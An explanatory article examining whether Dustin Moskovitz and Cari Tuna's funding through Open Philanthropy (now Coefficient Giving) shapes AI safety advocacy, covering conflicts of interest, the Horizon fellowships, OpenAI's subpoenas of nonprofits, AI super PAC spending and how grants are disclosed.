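# Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Asana: who pays for AI safety advocacy, and whether the money shapes it

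## The people, the organisations and the claim

AI safety advocacy is work meant to change law, policy or public opinion so as to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It differs from technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems more reliable and easier to control, although some organisations do both. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, are among the largest funders of AI safety advocacy. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics say this money makes AI safety advocacy a tool of technology billionaires. They cite a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, Moskovitz's software company Asana, and his shares in the AI company Anthropic.

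### Who they are

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg and others in 2004 and left in 2008 to start Asana. Asana sells software that office teams use to track their tasks and projects, and it has been publicly traded since 2020. Moskovitz was chief executive until 2025, when he became chair of the board. He owned a little over half of the company at the time.

Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* when she met Moskovitz. In 2011 they founded Good Ventures, a private foundation, to give away most of their wealth, and she left journalism to work on it full-time. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna say the foundation has given away more than $5 billion so far.

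A foundation of that size would normally employ people to find and check grants. Tuna explained in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university philanthropy centre, that she and Moskovitz chose instead to set up a separate project with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The project was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. Its staff investigate causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of those grants. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes this arrangement as "outsourced foundation staff". The donors remain close to the organisation. Both sit on the board of Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, and Open Philanthropy's official biography page, *Dustin Moskovitz*, lists them as the organisation's main funders.

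When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described a move from working primarily with one philanthropic partner to advising several. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), over $200 million in 2025. Good Ventures remains the largest donor. AI is not the organisation's only cause, and it is not clearly its biggest. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had committed $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's global health recommendations.

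OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and has since become a very large commercial business. Several of its former employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models. It entered the stock market at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

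Holden Karnofsky also connects nearly all of these organisations. He co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which he led or co-led until 2023. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

### Why this funder took up AI

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or effort will do the most good, and then put it there. The usual advice to rich donors is to follow their passions. Most people told Moskovitz and Tuna to do this, but the couple recall that it did not get them very far. A conversation with Karnofsky about iodine got them further. Iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and is easily prevented by adding iodine to salt. The couple wondered how many other serious problems could be prevented so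 easily.

Open Philanthropy formalised this idea in three criteria for comparing causes, which Coefficient Giving still uses: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how far additional money would help). Anyone who reasons this way will eventually consider unlikely catastrophes, because the harm would be vast and few donors pay for prevention. Cha (2014), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, a profile for the *Washington Post*, reported that the couple had already thought of asteroids when they decided to give their fortune away.

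Open Philanthropy added AI to its list of global catastrophic risks in March 2015, ranking biosecurity first and placing AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its staff had begun to look into AI but paused when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference led to an open letter, which persuaded them that many people with relevant expertise took the risks of AI seriously, and then to a $10 million commitment from Elon Musk for research. Musk's money also made them hesitate, because a cause with a rich new donor is less neglected.

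Open Philanthropy made its first sizeable AI grant that summer. The Future of Life Institute had invited research proposals, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought more of them deserved support than Musk's contribution would cover. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and that the combined money funded 37 of nearly 300 applications. Most of the funded work was academic research in computer science, with some in law, economics and policy, and little of it was advocacy in the sense used here.

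Karnofsky made the full argument a year later in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His main fears were that people might misuse such systems, or that the systems might pursue goals their designers hadn't intended, with results nobody could easily reverse. He thought a global catastrophe of the second kind was fairly unlikely. But he was reasoning in expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how probable it is, so a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a moderate one. His main doubt had been whether the problem was tractable, and conversations about open technical problems had weakened that doubt.

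Karnofsky also wrote that publicity about AI risk might lead to premature or counterproductive regulation, a worry that appears in the 2015 grant write-up too. He offered it as a reason for care in a field where well-meant work could do harm. A suspicious reader could instead attribute it to his working for a technology founder, and the text fits either reading.

Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI was founded and six years before Anthropic was. A financial interest in those two companies therefore cannot explain why Open Philanthropy took up the cause. It could still have affected what the funder did later, which is what the critics' claim is mostly about.

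### The claim in four steps

The accusation usually arrives as a single sentence, something like "Big Tech money is behind the AI safety lobby". It contains at least four separate assertions:

1. The money of Moskovitz and Tuna pays for much of AI safety advocacy.
2. The source of that money is "Big Tech".
3. That source gains if certain AI companies prosper.
4. The money moves the advocates' positions towards that gain.

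Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Those sums cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field and training them), so they do not show what share of advocacy the organisation pays for. Even if it paid for all of it, that dependence on one donor would not show where the donor's fortune came from, since advocacy could depend just as heavily on someone who had inherited a railway fortune.

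The claim that the money comes from "Big Tech" is true in the sense that Moskovitz got rich on Facebook shares. But his Facebook past does not show that a giant technology company decides where the grants go, because he left Facebook in 2008. Asana, the technology company he ran until 2025, is small compared with Facebook's owner, Meta. Even a fortune that came from Big Tech need not grow when OpenAI or Anthropic does well. Meta builds competing AI models, so someone whose wealth was all in Meta shares might well prefer OpenAI and Anthropic to do badly.

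Whether a funder stands to gain depends on what it owns. A grant gives the funder no share of the organisation, so the funder gets no richer if the organisation's value rises. An equity stake is ownership of part of a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. The 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant, while Moskovitz's Anthropic shares were an equity stake. Anyone who holds such a stake while paying for advocacy about how governments should treat AI companies has a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could bias how they carry out a duty. The conflict exists whether or not any bias has occurred, just as a judge has a conflict when her brother is the defendant, even if she would have ruled fairly.

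An owner may also give a gain away. Against Malaria Foundation announced a promise of such equity in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), so some of the proceeds of a successful AI company may buy mosquito nets. This makes personal greed a weaker explanation, but a philanthropist who wants to buy more nets still has an interest in the shares rising. The interest can extend beyond Moskovitz. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety funding to two stock-market listings, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80% of their equity. If safety groups expect some of that money, they also have a reason to hope that the share price holds up.

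Even if the funder does stand to gain, the last assertion, that the money moves the advocates' positions towards that gain, is true only if the money changed what the advocates say and the change favours the funder's financial interest. A shareholder in an AI company can fund a group that demands strict and costly rules for AI companies without trying to influence it. He can also press the group to demand stricter rules than it otherwise would, because he is afraid of the technology. In that case the money does change the group's position, but the accusation is still false because the change goes against his financial interest.

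This is why evidence for the earlier assertions does not establish the last one. Grants, investments, salaries and board seats leave records, and a funding tie is any documented connection of this kind. Critics can find many of them. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, lists past jobs, political donations and common funders among AI safety groups and infers a premeditated campaign. The ties it lists may all be genuine, but a list of ties cannot show by itself whether a group would have taken another position without the money.

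### Influence, selection and common cause

A funder and a grantee may agree for any of three ordinary reasons. The first is influence, which from here on means that the grantee takes a position it would not have taken without the money or the hope of getting it. The second is selection, where the funder picks groups that already hold positions it likes. The third is common cause, where the same ideas or social circle shaped both.

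A bicycle shop owner might pay for a residents' association's leaflets calling for cycle lanes. She would sell more bicycles if the town built the lanes. The association may have planned to ask for a car park until she offered to pay, which would be influence. It may have wanted cycle lanes for ten years, and she may have chosen it over other local groups for that reason, which would be selection. Or everyone on the street where she and the members live may have wanted cycle lanes since a lorry hit a child there, which would be common cause. A neighbour who knows only about the shop, the payment and the leaflets cannot tell which of these happened.

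He could learn something from what the association did if she stopped paying. If it had changed its position for her money, it would be free to go back to asking for a car park. If she had merely selected it because it already agreed with her, it would keep asking for cycle lanes, but with fewer leaflets, so the town would hear less from it. Selection can therefore do harm even when nobody changes their mind, because it affects whose opinion gets printed. If a common cause explained both her view and the members', they would all keep their view too, even if she sold the shop.

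Real cases mix the three, as the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute does. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the review panel's meeting and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on its money, which is a clear case of selection. The write-up also lists social ties. Staff overlapped with the effective altruism community, in which many people already worked on AI risk. One analyst was a friend and former colleague of a researcher who helped to run the competition, and the head of an institute that had submitted two proposals shared a house with two other staff members. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped to review the first round as a technical adviser. People this close would probably have agreed on a good deal without the grant.

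The hope of funding also seems to have affected what the institute told its funder, Open Philanthropy, about the quality of some research projects. GiveWell noted a "built-in tension" in dealing with an organisation that was both a partner and a fundraiser. The institute had an incentive to be frank about weak proposals, but also to make the competition look good. Open Philanthropy's staff found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's information had implied. A grantee changing its public position on AI policy would be a further step, and the write-up contains no sign of that.

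## Two opposite versions of the claim, and who makes them

Critics who say Moskovitz's money shapes AI safety advocacy disagree about how. In 2023 most of these critics were researchers who study the harms AI systems already cause. They said the money drew Washington's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would bind AI companies now. In 2025 the best-known critics were a White House adviser and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and the groups they accused were pressing for more rules.

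### Washington in 2023

The earlier version reached a wide audience through the news outlet Politico. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, specialists working for limited terms in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon said Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent since, because the amount depended on how many fellowships ran for another year.

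Some of the fellows worked for senators involved in AI legislation. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at two think tanks, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

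All this was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. The law is meant to help the government fill posts that need unusual skills by borrowing people from universities and think tanks, which typically keep paying them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Sometimes the government reimburses the lender, as it did every month when Georgetown continued the salary of a CSET project director who had entered government.

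Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might conceivably gain. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where they came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly separate foundation.

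Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its funding still came from there. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had not actively taken part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consultants for it. Both men pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

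Those precedents show that the practice is ordinary, but they don't address Stretton's objection, which was to funders with something at stake. The first half of his rule doesn't depend on money. Open Philanthropy had policy interests in AI whether or not anyone connected with it owned shares, and it said on its own website that it expected fellows to help with "drafting legislation". In an August 2022 document that Bordelon also found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. That is at most mild selection, since such an advertisement attracts like-minded people without excluding others.

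There is less evidence that the fellows changed anything. Heinrich's office said his fellow worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy himself. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have reasons to play down an outsider's role. Still, Bordelon documented that the fellows had access and an opportunity to influence policy, but did not identify a senator who took a position because of a fellow.

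His sources' larger complaint was about attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would act on AI once and then lose interest. If so, time spent on a hypothetical catastrophe would leave less for present harms. A spokesman for RAND answered that analysts could discuss both. Which side was right depends on how scarce congressional attention is, and neither side measured that.

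Raji's second complaint doesn't fit easily with her first. She said that requiring a government licence for work on advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the conditions. The worry here is that the funded experts want a binding rule that would benefit the leading companies. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources, not start-ups building less dangerous systems. The companies were split. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted that it "looks like picking winners".

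The best-documented push for licensing came from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by another technology billionaire, Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That same month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risk. RAND's spokesman said that the money did not affect its recommendations and that Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final.

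The coincidence of dates is weak evidence of influence, even though it looks bad. Someone already circulating a detailed plan in April probably didn't get his opinions from a grant that arrived that month, although the hope of a grant could have affected him earlier. Bordelon describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, so it is at least as likely that the funder backed people who already agreed with it, or that effective altruism explains both the grant and the plan.

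### The charge turns round

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets regulation to work for its own benefit. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fears about AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) summarises the charge as a claim that Anthropic was frightening people to get laws passed that would help Anthropic and burden smaller start-ups with paperwork.

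Anthropic had just endorsed SB 53, a Californian law on safety reporting, and was the only major AI company to have done so. But SB 53 applies to large AI companies, so it would be an odd way to harm small ones. Zeff added that a truly sophisticated strategist would probably not have antagonized the federal government.

Sacks soon began criticizing donors. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has catalogued hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune reported that, by her count, Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had together put more than $1 billion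 into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. That sum covers research as well as advocacy.

Donors' money would not easily explain the public's particular worries about AI, even if every dollar had gone on persuasion. Donors who fear catastrophe would probably have spread that fear, but Zeff cites a study in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that a year later, after months of anger about data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Safety groups may have added to the distrust, but people also had their own reasons for it.

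OpenAI suspected other billionaires of backing its critics. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Several nonprofits opposed the same restructuring, and one of them, Encode, filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI then sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In October 2025 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas, writing that the nonprofits' opposition "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination."

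According to Zeff, OpenAI subpoenaed the groups' communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also competes with OpenAI, and Encode's communications about its support for SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes another sent to the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) adds the San Francisco Foundation, which had to answer questions about its organising, its funding and any ties to Musk.

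The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Kwon said the subpoenas were part of the Musk lawsuit and were meant to reveal conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments about harmonising the bill with other standards. Zeff, however, reported that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to know who had funded the groups and whether those backers held equity.

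It's fair to ask whether Musk or Zuckerberg was paying, and critics ask much the same about Moskovitz and Anthropic. But a subpoena is a demand for evidence, so sending one doesn't make it more likely that either man was. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that received no subpoena, pointed out that much of the AI safety community is highly critical of xAI. Such a demand also harms a very small organisation, whatever its files contain. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

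### The $43 billion machine

The largest numbers come from the Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group which, in its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), places itself in the populist-conservative camp. In late April 2026 it published a report that put Moskovitz at the centre of a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. The executive summary of the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives these totals:

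- $5.9 billion already spent, including $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving;
- another $37.8 billion pledged;
- more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats;
- $135 million of that political giving from Moskovitz, all of it to Democrats.

Most of the headline figure is pledged money that has not yet been given. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* derives the same number from a *Forbes* estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 1.8% of the company. At the valuation of the time, their 80% pledges came to roughly $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. On the same assumptions, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion at Anthropic's later valuation of $1.5 trillion. Where the money will go is an open question, as the article's title suggests.

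Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, wrote that the groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The spending is real, but this description of it is misleading. About two-thirds of the total is Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion. That closely matches Transformer's figure for all the grants the organisation has ever made, so it includes grants for mosquito nets and other global health work.

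In his press release, Buzzetti, the group's president, applied the 99.8% figure to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, while the summary applies it to the full $611 million, which includes money from donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings. The two groups could have given in identical proportions, but that would be quite a coincidence. The proportions have also changed. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, traced $250,000 from Brown to a Republican super PAC. Brown turned to Republicans very recently, so this doesn't prove that Bull Moose miscounted in April.

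The claim about Moskovitz's $135 million is more modest, and federal filings could confirm or refute much of it, since they name donors to federal candidates and committees. But the total alone wouldn't show that the donations had anything to do with AI, because a rich Democrat may give to Democrats for many reasons.

The report also warns that fellowship programmes funded by Coefficient Giving have placed people in Senate offices and in the departments responsible for defence, homeland security and foreign affairs. Bordelon had described the same arrangement, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* had already retold the Horizon story for conservative readers in 2025. The critics in Bordelon's account thought the fellows would distract Congress from regulating AI companies, whereas the Bull Moose Project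 thinks such people contribute to too much regulation. It wants federal law to override state AI rules.

### What each version predicts

The two versions of the claim predict opposite responses to a bill that would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, admit outside auditors and pay fines for breaking their promises. If the money protects AI companies from binding rules, the groups it funds should oppose the bill, try to weaken it or change the subject to the distant future. If the money instead buys regulation that hurts AI companies, those groups should help write the bill and complain that the fines are too low.

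If Raji or Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the beneficiaries are companies big enough to bear the cost of a rule that also applies to their smaller competitors. Groups acting for those companies should oppose exemptions for start-ups, or at least not care about them, while groups that mean what Levine told Politico should want the exemptions. Details of a bill, such as the revenue threshold above which it applies, are therefore more informative than speeches about it.

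Both versions could be partly right about an advocate who demands strict rules on catastrophic risk and ignores bias and copyright. Raji would be right about where the advocate's attention goes, and Sacks would be right that the advocate wants regulation. But nobody can reasonably treat support for a rule as proof of capture and opposition to it as proof of protection, because then no behaviour would count against the accusation.

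### The accusers' own money

The same four steps can be applied to the people who accuse Moskovitz. For the AI industry, it is easier to establish who pays and what they stand to gain, because much of the money goes to super PACs. These American political committees must file reports naming their donors, and may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

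The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It favours light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. By early 2026, it and its associated organisations had announced $125 million in commitments, including over $70 million in cash in hand, according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026). Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to filings reviewed by *Fortune* (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Their firm has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and is a major investor in OpenAI.

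OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, but Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to donate more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes the months around that message. OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman defended the gift by saying he had made it in a personal capacity. Levine had likewise stressed Open Philanthropy's separation from Horizon, so a reader who doubts one defence probably has reason to examine the other closely.

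*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports larger totals for political giving over the whole election cycle, with $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, most of it to help Republicans. The Brockman figure agrees with Stan's only if half of the money went to recipients other than Leading the Future. The $166 million may not all have been about AI.

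The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few leading individuals to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which need not name their donors. That figure excludes the cost of lobbying. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules across the country. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta planned to put $20 million into a Californian committee and $45 million into another for its own campaign in state elections.

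Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's article says that 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats and little record on AI. Selection, in which donors back people who already agree with them, explains this spending poorly, because the candidates often had no established position to reward. The donors may have hoped to win the candidates' goodwill for later, which would be influence if it worked.

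Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, which would put it ahead of Leading the Future. Stan gives a total of only $79 million for all AI super PACs, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White, but that count covers only House and Senate races. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents on that race, but Bores lost.

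Public First's best-known backer is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The two gifts made up half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC. Other Anthropic employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

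Anthropic gave the nonprofit corporate money on the condition that it be used for public education and policy work, not to support or oppose candidates. Many journalists had assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertising, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. By then, the belief that a rich company was backing Public First had probably helped it look like a match for Leading the Future.

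The condition also restrains the group less than it seems to. A nonprofit of this type may not make election work its primary activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. So if Public First Action spends the $40 million on education, as the condition requires, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

The Bull Moose Project's accusation has circulated in this same contest. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reproduces a passage from the *New York Post*'s coverage of the report, which quotes Nathan Leamer on an "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer is executive director of Build American AI, which Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* identifies as the nonprofit affiliate of Leading the Future.

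## How the fortune becomes grants, and how much of the field it pays for

Super PACs have to name their donors, so anyone can look up what Andreessen or Brockman gave. Moskovitz and Tuna's money, by contrast, usually starts as company shares, passes into a foundation or another charitable account, and reaches an AI safety group after staff at Coefficient Giving recommend a grant. The law requires a lot of disclosure at some of these steps and very little at others.

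### From Facebook shares to Good Ventures

Moskovitz kept his shares when he left Facebook in 2008. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning donors, puts his stake in 2011 at 6% of the company and his fortune at $2.7 billion. By late 2025 he had about $11 billion of his own, according to Forbes India, and Good Ventures held roughly another $10 billion.

The couple alone decide how much of this to give away and when. Outsiders can track only some of the shares. American securities law requires a public company's directors to report their trades in its shares, so Moskovitz has to disclose what he does with his Asana stock. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must also report the holding. Moskovitz has no role at Meta, so if his stake there is now below 5%, he can keep or sell it without reporting it publicly.

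Much of the money then goes to the Good Ventures Foundation, which the couple created in 2012. They can't take back what they have given, but they still control the foundation. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three board members: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The foundation pays none of them a salary.

This part of the route is the easiest to inspect because a private foundation must publish a tax return every year. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the returns up to June 2024. In total, they show the foundation had received about $6.1 billion and paid out about $1.6 billion for charitable purposes. It still held $7.9 billion, partly because its investments had grown.

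The returns also list the grantees. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the Horizon fellowships since the first group of fellows. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises a return that lists $11.84 million for Horizon, $17.89 million for Georgetown's CSET and $10.5 million for RAND. The assets in that return match those for the year to June 2023. These three policy organisations received about 13% of the $312 million in grants that the return lists.

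Readers could therefore find part of what the spokesman withheld, but only after the return appeared. The return describes the purpose of the Horizon and RAND grants only as "general support", a phrase that recurs throughout the later list in Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*. That purpose would cover a RAND paper either for or against licensing AI developers.

### The less visible routes

The couple also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities. The donor gets a tax deduction when they pay money in and can later advise the charity where to send it. The charity publishes its grants but does not have to say which donor's account each one came from.

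An older Good Ventures charity, which closed in 2018, awarded over $64 million in 2016, and just under $60 million of that went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a provider of donor-advised funds, according to InfluenceWatch. The charity's tax return showed that transfer but not which groups eventually got the money.

Roughly half of the couple's giving appears to have bypassed the foundation. Forbes India reported that they had donated more than $4 billion by late 2025, including more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That leaves about $3.4 billion by mid-2024, when the foundation had paid out $1.6 billion. The two totals may count gifts differently, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

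Another vehicle is a limited liability company, an ordinary private company that can make investments as well as gifts. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*, an older page, describes Good Ventures LLC as a for-profit investment firm that gives its net earnings to the foundation. Such companies disclose much less than foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency Concerns* explained that a similar company set up by Zuckerberg would not have to name the businesses or nonprofits it contracted with.

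Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?* gives some credit to donors who run a foundation alongside a philanthropic LLC, because part of their operation is then public and must give money away. Moskovitz and Tuna do this, but Good Ventures now discloses less than it used to. Its older page named the company and the donor-advised fund, while it now mentions only "other entities that make grants and investments".

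Coefficient Giving voluntarily fills much of the disclosure gap by keeping a public database of grants, whichever account pays for them. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites a grant record for $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. The law requires less disclosure than this from a donor-advised fund, but because the database is voluntary, outsiders can't check that it is complete.

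### Who chooses the grantee

Good Ventures has no staff, so in practice people at Coefficient Giving decide which grants to make. A grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends an amount. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work now needs active approval from only one other person. Good Ventures or another entity then awards the money.

Coefficient Giving can approve a grant quickly. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is a prize-winning mathematician who wants to draw other mathematicians into AI safety. When two people decide on a grant, a donor has few opportunities to interfere, but few colleagues might notice if one of the two had a bias.

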